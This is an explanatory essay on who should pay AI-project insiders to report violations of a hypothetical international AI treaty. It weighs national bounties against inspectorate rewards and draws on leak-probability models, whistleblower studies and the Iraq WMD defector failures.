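# Who Should Pay AI Insiders to Report Treaty Violations: Rival Governments or an International Inspectorate?

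## What are the two kinds of reward, and why might an AI agreement need them?

An international agreement to limit AI development would be a treaty in which governments promise not to build, or let companies build, AI systems beyond a certain scale. Governments might sign one because they fear misuse, war or a loss of control over the systems themselves. No such agreement is in force. If one were, each party would want to check that the others were keeping it, a process arms-control specialists call *verification*. Much of this would rely on satellites, registers of computer chips and cameras in data centres, but some could rely on people who work on AI projects and are willing to report violations. A reward might persuade more of them to speak, and either a rival government or the treaty's own inspectors could offer it.

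Suppose a government has signed the treaty and declared its data centres, but runs a large training project in a building it left off the list. An engineer who maintains the network there has worked out what the building is for. Her own government runs the project, so she gains nothing by telling the local police and may put herself in danger.

She could go to a rival government that has advertised a reward for this kind of information. Its officers would judge her story, pay her if they believed it, and perhaps help her leave. They would also decide how to use her information, and might accuse her government publicly, protest privately or say nothing. Or she could go to the *inspectorate*, the international body that receives declarations, inspects sites and reports on compliance. Its staff would compare her account with what her government had declared and could press for a visit to the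 building.

A *national bounty* is a reward that one government, acting alone, offers for information about another country's AI programme. A *treaty-body reward* is one that the inspectorate offers and pays. The engineer is an *AI insider*, meaning anyone with direct knowledge of an AI project, including researchers, engineers, data-centre workers, suppliers and officials.

| | National bounty | Treaty-body reward |
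|---|---|---|
| Who offers it | One government, about another country's AI programme | The inspectorate, under rules that the parties have agreed |
| Who receives the information | That government's diplomats, police or intelligence officers | The inspectorate's staff |
| Who checks it | The same government, with its own intelligence | The inspectorate, with declarations, monitoring data and site visits |
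| Who pays | That government's treasury | The inspectorate's budget, to which the accused state may itself contribute |
| Who protects the insider | That government, which can take her in | The inspectorate can keep her name secret, but a member state has to give her refuge |

The engineer's legal position also differs. If she takes a national bounty, she passes her country's secrets to a foreign state, and if she leaves to do so she is a *defector* in the ordinary sense, whereas a treaty-body reward is for reporting the breach of a promise her own government made. A government with something to hide may well treat both as treason.

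### A national reward in practice

The United States has run a national reward programme, Rewards for Justice, for about four decades. Through it, the State Department offers money for information it considers important to American security. The programme has paid more than $250 million to more than 125 people, or roughly $2 million each, according to Radio Free Asia figures in The Lion's *State Department offers $10 million reward for information on Russian cyber spies*.

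In 2026 the department offered up to $10 million for information that would identify or locate members of two hacking groups, tracked as UNC5792 and UNC4221. The groups had targeted the Signal and WhatsApp accounts of officials and journalists. The Record's *US posts $10 million reward over Russian cyber campaign targeting Signal, WhatsApp* reports that American authorities link one group to the border guards of the FSB, Russia's security service, and the other to Russian military intelligence. The Lion reports that the department also asked about technical support staff, contractors and financial infrastructure, among other things, and suggests that the likely sources are Russian insiders.

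Earlier offers show how such a programme protects its informants. The department took tips on North Korean hackers over Tor, a network that hides a user's identity and location, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Doubles Reward for Info on North Korean Hackers*. An offer concerning three FSB officers included "a reward and relocation", as quoted by the website Digitpatrox.

A government that wanted to offer a bounty on a rival's AI project could reuse most of this, but the target would be different in kind. The Russian hackers are accused of attacking Americans, while an engineer at a foreign AI laboratory may be breaking no American law. Without a treaty, a bounty on her project is hard to describe as anything but a purchase of secrets. If a treaty exists, the government can at least say that it wants evidence of a breach.

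A search of news reports in late 2026 found no Rewards for Justice offer aimed at a rival's AI developers, but it did not cover the State Department's own list, so an offer that the press ignored could exist. The nearest American scheme would reward people who expose smugglers of American chips. The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026, and the bill went on to the House of Representatives, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). It would create a reward programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. According to Lawfare, an informant would receive 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty, along with confidentiality and protection from retaliation. An engineer who reported a secret training run would get nothing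 unless its chips had arrived illegally.

### What an agreement might prohibit

What insiders could usefully report depends on what the treaty forbids. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race towards AI that far exceeds human ability, and their draft is correspondingly strict. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. A milder treaty would forbid less and need informants less, so the draft is best read as a case where the need for them is high.

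The draft contains three main prohibitions. One limits the computing used to train an AI system, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs). Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and it may use only methods on an approved list. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the draft's limit, to train DeepSeek-V3, a language model close to the state of the art in mid-2025.

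The agreement also prohibits keeping any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (AI chips made by Nvidia) outside a facility that its government has declared to the inspectorate. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this limit by calculating how long such a cluster would take to do prohibited things. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where training is prohibited.

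The draft would also require parties to stop research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training methods that spread a run over many scattered sites, and on better AI chips. It does so because better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. After three more years at that pace, a system that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take less than 4 × 10²², and limits on chips would be much less effective.

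### How inspectors would check, and what they could miss

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Most of the mechanisms in the 2025 draft start from chips. Each government would give the inspectorate a register of its covered clusters within 120 days of the treaty's start and update it at least every 90 days. New chips would be fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. At declared sites, inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would help show whether the machines were training new systems or only running old ones.

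Outside the declared sites, governments would rely on *national technical means*, the treaty term for a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception. If these tools or any other source produced credible information about a suspicious place, a party could ask for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to that place.

These tools should work well against very large projects. A data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. These are informed guesses, and nobody has tested them against a government that was trying to hide something. But they look worrying beside the draft's own arithmetic. On the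 same assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, and a cluster of 100 would reach it in about four months. A project small enough to make detection doubtful could therefore still commit the central violation of the treaty.

A large training run also does not have to happen in one building. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites of, say, 5,000 chips each act as one. This is a main reason they prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Tracking could still miss chips, because companies have already sold a great many, and a government could leave some of those off its first register or divert new ones before anyone counted them.

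Small research teams are even harder to find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half came from work that used less computing power than eight H100s provide. The 2025 draft would let anyone keep twice that much undeclared, so such a team could break the research ban while obeying every rule about chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

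The need for scale partly answers this worry, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. A team that wanted to advance the frontier would eventually need more machines, which would make it easier to spot. If it tried to use a declared cluster, inspectors reviewing the training code might notice an unpublished method. These safeguards would be weaker if the team belonged to a government that also had a secret cluster, and Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

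Military sites pose a different problem. A satellite can photograph the building, but armed forces and intelligence agencies have ordinary reasons to run computers there and keep foreigners out. The 2025 draft partly accommodates this, since sensitive facilities could have less physical access for foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues want whistleblowers partly because states may be unable to gather intelligence on what rivals do inside military facilities.

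Challenge inspections would not close all of these gaps, because somebody has to know which building to name. The draft also requires the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so it seems either could block a visit to its own territory. After approval, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and no country would have to accept more than 20 visits a year. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already have a right to short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, but as Scher notes, no member has ever used it.

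The other checks are most likely to miss banned research by a handful of people, undeclared clusters of up to perhaps a few thousand chips, training runs split across several modest sites, chips that drop out of the register, and almost anything inside a military base. At least one person knows about each of these violations, so the 2025 draft includes a reporting channel for whistleblowers. It offers them asylum but doesn't promise payment.

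### How many insiders there are

The number of people who could know about a violation is small by the standards of most industries. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ on the order of 5,000 technical staff. They started with the 2,708 contributors whom companies credited on six models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and 199, 177 and 168 for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. They then rounded up generously because other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, do not publish comparable lists.

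The method is crude, because companies differ in whom they credit and a list of contributors is weak evidence of who would join a secret project. Still, it gives a usable order of magnitude. The lists contain 544 names for the three Chinese models and 2,164 for the three American ones. If the lists were a fair guide, which is doubtful given how many companies they leave out, an American bounty on Chinese developers would have about a quarter as many potential takers as a Chinese bounty on American developers.

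The group that matters most is probably smaller. Scher and colleagues estimate that hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, and cite an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. The wider group is much larger. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip and hardware companies employ around a million. Few of these people would ever see a secret project, but some would sell it chips or install them, and an electrician or a customs official may be able to report an undeclared building without understanding the research inside it.

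Only insiders close to a violation have information to sell. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut frontier AI research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. If headcount fell by the same proportion, between 50 and 500 of the 5,000 would still be doing forbidden work, spread across all the remaining projects. A large hidden data centre might have dozens of people who could expose it, but a banned research team of four would have only its own members, who probably know and trust one another.

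The number of potential informants may also shrink over time. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A government with capable models and a secret cluster would then need far fewer researchers, and the people left to report it would mostly be those who supply its chips, maintain its power and guard the site.

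## How much could paid insiders add to the verification of an AI agreement?

How much a reward adds depends on how many people know about a violation and how likely each of them is to report it. Suppose that N people know, and that each has the same probability p of reporting it within a year. Each then stays silent with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently of one another, they all stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them reports is

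1 − (1 − p)^N

Consider a hidden project that 200 people understand, about the number DeepSeek credited on DeepSeek-V3. If each person had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 18 percent. If a reward raised each person's chance to 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one report would be 33 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real rate for a secret AI project. But a reward could matter even if it persuaded only one more person in a thousand to report each year.

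The table gives the chance of at least one report in a year for projects of other sizes.

| People who know | p = 0.1% | p = 0.2% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (a small research team) | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 50 (the staff of a hidden data centre) | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 200 | 18% | 33% | 87% |
| 500 | 39% | 63% | 99% |

The chance of a report also grows the longer a project has to stay secret. Over three years, the 200-person project would have a 45 percent chance of producing at least one report at the lower rate and a 70 percent chance at the higher one. The team of four would probably stay hidden even if a reward made each member ten times as likely to talk.

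### Where a realistic value of p might come from

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p for other kinds of secret, using nearly the same formula to ask whether thousands of scientists could have faked the moon landings. He took three real secrets that insiders had exposed, assumed that each had at least an even chance of leaking by the time it did, and calculated the value of p that this implied. The estimate was about 4 in a million per person per year for both PRISM, a surveillance programme at America's National Security Agency (NSA), and the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. It was 245 in a million, or about 0.02 percent, for a scandal over unsound forensic tests at the FBI.

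At the FBI rate, a 200-person project would produce a report in about 5 percent of years, and at the lowest rate in fewer than one year in a thousand. The illustrative values above are four to eight times the highest rate Grimes found. His estimates understate how often each insider talks because he counted every employee who could conceivably have known, including all 30,000 NSA staff. They may also overstate it, as he concedes, because he used only secrets that came out. Nobody was offering these insiders a reward from abroad, so his figures are better read as a baseline that a reward might raise.

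The FBI case also shows that a report does not always lead to a discovery. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the scandal, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors over about five years, and they ignored them. The formula counts such a letter as a success. It also gives little information about corroboration. With 200 people and p at 0.2 percent, the chance that two or more of them report in the same year is only about 6 percent, so whoever received the information would usually have to judge whether it was false from one person's word.

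The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. It matters little if some staff are loyal and others are not, because one willing person is enough, but the calculation overstates the chance of a report if the same thing silences everybody. A government running a secret project would choose its staff for loyalty, watch their communications and tell each of them as little as possible. If nine such projects in ten had staff who would never talk, and each person in the tenth had a 2 percent chance of reporting, the average p would still be 0.2 percent, but the chance of a report from a 200-person project picked at random would fall from 33 percent to about 10 percent.

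Dependence could also have the opposite effect. If security officers arrested one member of the team, several others might decide to leave while they could. Grimes makes a similar point about conspirators who start to disappear.

Automating the work and sending researchers home would not remove the risk that insiders report a violation, because former staff still know what they did. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a related error in Grimes's original equations, which allowed the chance of exposure to fall as the number of conspirators shrank. The chance that a secret has already leaked cannot fall over time.

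### Why people have reported wrongdoing before

Knowing what moves people to report would help us estimate p rather than guess it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks for evidence on this in 30 cases, drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. Wikipedia keeps one list, and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, keeps the other. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and news reports. They left a field blank when the evidence was thin, so many of their results are ranges.

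At least 87 percent of the 30 whistleblowers had a moral motive, and at least a third had a grudge. Money played a part for eight of them (27 percent) and could have been the sole motive for only one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. These figures are weak evidence that money hardly matters, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

Between 57 and 67 percent of these insiders suffered retaliation for reporting, most often harassment or dismissal, and at least 13 percent received death threats. Only four (13 percent) are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it.

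The study has serious limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. The sample contains only people who reported successfully and became well known, and 73 percent of the cases were in the United States. The low figure for anonymity is probably an artefact, because people who stay anonymous seldom end up on lists of famous whistleblowers. More importantly, nobody can estimate p from the study, because it leaves out nearly everyone who knew about wrongdoing and kept quiet. It cannot show whether conscience leads one troubled employee in two to report, or one in a thousand.

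The sample is relevant to the engineer at the unlisted data centre, since 43 percent of the cases involved government bodies and intelligence was the most common industry. But most of the people in it worked for organisations in a country with courts and a free press. Her country may have neither, and she could be imprisoned for something that would only get an American employee fired.

Her route would probably be different too. Half of the whistleblowers in the sample first told somebody inside their organisation, and at least 83 percent eventually went outside. An engineer on a secret state project who told her manager first would identify herself to the people most likely to punish her. She would need to know about an outside channel before she had anything to report.

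The finding about moral motives supports one hope of Scher and colleagues, that people working on a secret training run may be afraid of what it could produce. Some probably would be, but a government would try to recruit people who were not, and an engineer who believed that her country's rivals were also cheating might see secrecy as her moral duty.

### How an inspectorate could reach insiders

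Insiders are among the more practical options in proposals for verifying AI agreements. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and think governments could set them up in less than a year, whereas many of the technical mechanisms they discuss need years of research. They add that people can report on commitments too loosely worded for any instrument to check. Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research and puts whistleblowers first among those aimed at covert projects. He judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective methods against these projects. These are informed judgements, and none of the proposals tests how many insiders would come forward.

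Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They interviewed 18 experts and described six largely separate ways to verify that a state is complying. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The plan covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so it is less useful against a small research team.

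An insider may have no safe way to send a message. Encrypted connections and anonymity tools such as Tor protect a message as it crosses the internet, but not against a camera above the desk or hidden software on the sender's computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the inspectorate secure a building near the project's offices and that the treaty require the government to send relevant employees there regularly. Because all of them would go, a visit would not mark anyone as an informant. All visits would be the same length, so a whistleblower would not stand out by staying longer.

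The obvious way to cheat would be to leave important employees off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with scientific publications and social media, and test whether each visitor knew what someone in that job should know. Each impostor would also be another person who could report the deception.

During a visit, an employee could read the government's declaration about her work and report whether it was true, using a computer whose screen neither the inspectors nor the government's representative could see. The inspectors would learn whether the declaration matched her experience, but would not see the code or data in it.

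This could raise N, because a technician who has no idea that his laboratory is breaking a treaty could still have evidence of the violation. He might know that a cluster was busy in March, for example, while the declaration lists it as idle. But the method would reach only people at declared organisations, because staff of a data centre that the government has never mentioned would not be on any list.

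Baker and colleagues also set out who would know about each type of violation. Researchers and the officials who gave the orders would know about almost any of them. Suppliers, site staff, and people in finance and procurement would also know about a hidden data centre. Attempts to defeat other checks would involve more people. A government that wanted to plant a flaw in a monitored chip might need hardware-security specialists, and one academic interviewed for the paper thought the United States had only 100 to 200 of them. An interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many people at a chipmaker would normally hear of a change to a chip's design.

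States could partly address automation by requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation. The idea is speculative, and a cheating government would be highly motivated to defeat it.

The plan encourages reports with money, asylum, training and public statements that whistleblowing is legitimate. As a precedent for such statements, Scher cites a 1973 order by CIA director James Schlesinger that all employees report any activity outside the agency's charter. Leaders can use such an order to tell employees that reporting is part of their job, and it costs almost nothing. However, a leader who had approved the violation would not mean it.

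Baker and colleagues consider the programme ready to implement but its effectiveness unclear. They warn that a determined government might choose loyal staff and strictly limit what each of them knows, so that everyone who knows enough to reveal a violation is willing to lie.

Baker and colleagues also note that regular visits depend on the host government's cooperation. A rival government offering a bounty would have no right to meet insiders, so it would have to wait for them to travel or rely on the internet channels that Baker and colleagues consider unsafe for closely watched staff. The inspectorate could both offer rewards and meet insiders in person. A national bounty may work nearly as well for suppliers and building workers, who are watched less closely and could use Tor with less risk.

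### What a state that expects leaks might do

Scher and colleagues argue that the possibility of whistleblowing would deter violations even if no insider ever reported one. Beri and Baker explain that a state could gain by breaking an agreement while its rivals obeyed it, and that an international whistleblower programme would make this less attractive by raising the risk of exposure.

A simple model suggests when paid insiders could deter cheating. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats unnoticed and loses C if the others find out. On average, it gains from cheating when the chance of exposure is below G / (G + C). If G and C are equal, this threshold is 50 percent. Suppose also that satellites, chip registers and inspections have a 30 percent chance of exposing a given project. Adding insiders who independently have an 18 percent chance of exposing it raises the total to 43 percent,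 so the government would still expect to gain from cheating. If a reward raised the insiders' chance to 33 percent, the total would be 53 percent, and the government would expect to lose.

The result in this example depends on the assumption that the government would gain as much from success as it would lose from exposure. A government that expected a secret project to give it a decisive military advantage might think success would help it nine times as much as exposure would hurt it. It would then cheat unless the chance of exposure was above 90 percent, and insiders could make exposure that likely only in a large project whose staff were unusually willing to talk. Deterrence would also be weak if the treaty's penalties were light, or if the government thought its rivals would accuse it whatever it did.

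On the other hand, fear of informants might deter a government more than the true value of p would justify, because it cannot know which of its engineers has read the advertisement. The government might keep the project small, screen everyone and stop teams from talking to each other, all of which slow research that depends on sharing results. Cutting the staff who understand the project from 200 to 50 would reduce the chance of a report from 18 to 5 percent at the lower rate, but leave only a quarter of the people to do the work. If such precautions turned into a wider crackdown, they could also reduce the number of honest reports.

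Insiders would add less to the confidence of the other parties, because silence is weak evidence of compliance. Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a state is running a secret 200-person project. If p, each person's chance of reporting in a given year, is 0.1 percent, a year without a report should lower this only to 17 percent. If p is 0.2 percent, three years without a report would lower it to about 7 percent. But the inspectors would need a reasonable estimate of p to make either calculation, and if staff were too frightened to speak, inspectors would receive no reports whether or not the state was cheating.

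### Could money displace moral motives?

If most people report out of conscience, paying them might backfire. Payment can change how people see an act, so that someone who would have done it because it was right no longer wants to do it for money. Psychologists call this motivational crowding. *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023) reviews the economic theory and finds that rewards strengthen incentives to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects.

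In the most worrying experiment, described in *Reporting peers' wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2023) asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. He offered some of them money for reporting an absence. Separately, he told some what penalties absentees might face and promised others that the government would never see their reports.

When reports could lead to punishment, 15 percent of employees reported a colleague when offered no reward, and 10 percent did when offered one. When reports had no consequences, the reward raised reporting from 6 to 12 percent. Fiorin concludes that people dislike being paid to harm others, and that this dislike can outweigh the appeal of the money.

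If a reward affected AI insiders in the same proportions, the effect on detection could be large in either direction. With 200 insiders and p starting at 0.2 percent, the chance of a report in a year would fall from 33 to 23 percent in the first case and rise to 55 percent in the second. The proportions could easily differ in another country and on a much graver matter, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

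Other evidence is more favourable to payment. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that financial rewards significantly increased reporting of lawbreaking and did not substantially crowd out motives based on expected social approval or disapproval. But in another experiment, *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, rewards discouraged reporting in certain contexts. Beri and Baker cite a literature review that found rewards generally increase reporting, while the experiments on crowding out conflict. They think the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. They also mention a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers whose lawsuits entitled them to a share of the money recovered. These whistleblowers still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Their accounts may be self-flattering, but the prospect of a large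 payment evidently had not deterred them from reporting.

Reports about a secret AI project would certainly have consequences, so Fiorin's discouraging result is the natural comparison. But a hidden training run is a much more serious wrong than a missed day at work, and an engineer who thinks it endangers her family may not feel that exposing it harms anyone. She would probably worry most about colleagues at her own level, whom her government might punish while the officials responsible went free.

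Who pays could matter as well. An engineer might accept money from an inspectorate that her government had agreed to support, but refuse it from a rival government. No experiment here compares the two, so this is a guess, but it favours payment by the inspectorate. Either payer could reduce the problem by letting informants refuse the money, or by describing it as support for people who have lost their jobs and homes.

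### Is money or a safe exit the scarcer thing?

The main deterrents in the 30 cases were social pressure (present in at least 47 percent), fear of retaliation (at least 43 percent), and doubt that anyone would act on the report (at least 40 percent). A reward doesn't directly address any of them, and all three could be worse in a secret state project.

Insiders' doubt that anyone would act on their reports could be a particular problem for an inspectorate if the United States and China could each block a visit to its own territory, as the 2025 draft seems to allow. An engineer in either country would have little reason to risk her freedom to report a violation if her own government could vote to block the inspection.

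Rewards would also appeal to some insiders much more than others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. By comparison, the average Rewards for Justice payment of about $2 million is unlikely to impress a leading researcher. It could be worth decades of wages to an electrician, a security guard or a clerk at a chip distributor, so a modest reward may buy more information from peripheral workers than from core staff.

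The size of the reward is harder to set than in finance. Under the usual American model, which Scher recommends, as do Beri and Baker, informants receive a share of the resulting fine, as they would under the chip-smuggling bill. But a government that breaks an AI treaty may never pay a fine, leaving nothing to share. According to the economic theory that Beri and Baker draw on, the reward should rise with the wrongdoer's expected gain and the informant's personal losses. Both would be very high for a secret AI project, and no sum could sensibly make up for a relative's imprisonment. For this reason, Scher suggests extending guarantees of asylum to the whistleblower's family.

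Safe exit therefore looks harder to provide than money, at least for the people who know most. A large government could easily afford a handful of multimillion-dollar rewards, and an inspectorate could manage the expense. A refuge abroad requires a country willing to take in a whole family, and it helps only insiders who can get there. Beri and Baker recommend that the United States offer foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which it grants to people who help its investigators. But a government with a secret project would probably hold its researchers' passports, or let them travel only while their families stayed at home. Suppliers and contractors with business abroad could leave more easily, but they know less about what the machines are being used for.

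## How reliable is information that a government buys about its rival?

A reward that persuades more insiders to speak will also attract people who are mistaken or lying. A contractor with a grudge might describe a cluster he never saw, and an exile who wants the government overthrown might describe one that does not exist. Whoever pays has to judge which reports are true, usually before anyone can visit the building.

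One failure of this kind came before the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. American intelligence agencies had judged that Saddam Hussein's government held chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no active programmes and no stocks beyond some chemical weapons made before 1991. People remember the case because it went so wrong, so it can't show how often bought information is false. But it is unusually well documented, because official inquiries later set out who made the false claims, who sponsored them and why officials believed them.

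### What the defectors claimed

The Iraqi National Congress (INC), led by the exile Ahmad Chalabi, was a coalition of opposition groups that wanted to remove Saddam Hussein. The State Department gave its foundation nearly $33 million between March 2000 and September 2003, according to GAO's audit for Congress, *Issues Affecting Funding of Iraqi National Congress Support Foundation* (2004). About $10 million of this was for a television station. Some of the rest paid for an information collection programme, through which the INC gathered reports on Iraq and introduced defectors to American intelligence officers.

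State Department auditors questioned about half of the first $4.3 million, though they found no evidence of fraud. Officials also doubted that the information was useful, and in May 2002 the department decided to stop paying for it. The Defense Department took over the programme. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the United States Government's Relationship with the Iraqi National Congress*, a senior defence official said that the deputy national security adviser wanted to keep one of the few sources on Iraq because there might soon be a war. Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Cuts Funding to Iraqi Exiles in INC* (2004) reports that the government decided to end the payments, by then $335,000 a month, only in May 2004.

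Two INC-linked defectors influenced the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, meant to be the American agencies' most authoritative joint judgement on Iraq's weapons. One described a new nuclear facility. Kerr, in *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*, writes that the Iraq Survey Group later found no sign of nuclear work there and that American intelligence officials came to believe he had never visited it. The other defector said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile biological laboratories. Early in 2003 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reviewed what INC defectors had told its officers and judged no more than a third of it potentially useful. Following up that third mostly produced nothing, according to unnamed officials in a press report summarised by the security website OODA Loop (2003).

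The most damaging informant, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, had no connection with the INC. In early 2000 he began talking to a foreign intelligence service, which passed his claims to the DIA but would not give the Americans direct access to him. By September 2001 the DIA had circulated almost 100 of his reports. He said that Iraq had built biological-weapons plants on trailers, one of which had begun production as early as 1997, and that he had witnessed a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers.

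The fullest account of how Curveball's story was discredited is the *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) by the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction, often called Silberman–Robb after its chairmen. Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the programme began. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The people he named as the plants' designers did not know him. At the site where he said the trailers came and went, a six-foot wall blocked their route. Coalition forces captured two trailers in 2003 that seemed to match his description, but they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

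By then Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had presented the mobile plants to the UN Security Council. According to the National Security Archive, a research group, his claims about Iraq's biological weapons relied mainly on Curveball. CIA officers did not question Curveball until March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports that May.

### Why officials believed them

Some informants lie for personal gain. CIA investigators suspected that Curveball had lied to win permanent asylum. In 2002 one CIA officer noted that he was more forthcoming when he needed help to resettle, and that he reported less once he had the equivalent of a green card (permanent US residence). This complicates the case for offering insiders a safe exit, because asylum may be what an honest engineer most needs but also gives others a reason to lie. There is less evidence that cash has this effect. Several INC defectors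 apparently invented or exaggerated their credentials, but the American money went to the INC for its staff, offices and programmes, and the auditors describe no payments for individual claims.

Exile groups can have a political reason to mislead. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2006 that the Iraqi National Congress had tried to influence American policy by providing false information, according to *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*. Muhammad al-Zubaidi, a former member, said that colleagues had deliberately exaggerated defectors' accounts to draw the United States into war, according to AFP's *Defectors' reports on WMD embellished* (2004). He had broken with the group, so he may have had his own reasons for saying this.

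How much the INC mattered is disputed. The Silberman–Robb commission judged that its sources had a negligible effect on overall American assessments, and Chalabi welcomed this as a vindication in The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns*. Five Republican senators dissented from their own committee's criticism on similar grounds, according to a press story reposted on the website ShadowSpear (2006). But the commission and the committee agreed that two INC-linked defectors made false claims, both of which got into the estimate.

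Buyers can also want to believe what they hear, and the commission put most of the blame on this. American analysts had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 1991, and they assumed that Iraq was now hiding a new programme. When two foreign services pointed out in 2001 that satellite images showed a wall that contradicted Curveball's account, analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. In a memorandum, the CIA interpreted UN inspectors' years of fruitless searches as a sign that the mobile plants were well hidden.

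The checks on sources were weak too. The DIA officers who circulated Curveball's reports thought judging his truthfulness was the analysts' job, while the analysts mostly judged whether his story was technically plausible. A CIA memorandum from December 2002 listed, among the reasons to trust him, that American contractors had successfully replicated his design. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms-control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that no replication took place.

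The Iraqi National Congress defector who described mobile laboratories had passed a lie-detector test, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war*. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in a May 2002 notice that he was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report. His claim reappeared in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate and in Colin Powell's speech to the UN, and nobody told Powell about the notice.

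The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. The analysts believed what they wrote, which makes the case more worrying for any future buyer. Informants weren't the only source of error. The mistaken estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons came largely from dubious readings of satellite images, so a government that relied on satellites instead of informants could make similar mistakes.

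### How often a tip would be right

Even an unprejudiced buyer would receive many false tips if most suspicions were wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 suspected secret AI projects are real, and that 30 percent of the real ones yield a tip. The buyer then receives 15 true tips. If 10 percent of the 950 innocent projects yield false tips, the buyer also receives 95 false ones, and only 14 percent of the 110 tips are right. If only 2 percent of innocent projects yield false tips, there are 19 false ones, and 44 percent of the 34 tips are right.

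These rates are illustrative, but the rule behind them is general:

odds after a tip = odds before × (rate of tips about real projects ÷ rate of tips about innocent ones)

Before any tip, the odds that a suspected project is real are 1 to 19. If the false-tip rate is 10 percent, a tip is 3 times as likely when the project is real as when it isn't, so a tip raises the odds to 3 to 19. If the false-tip rate is 2 percent, a tip is 15 times as likely when the project is real, and the odds rise to 15 to 19.

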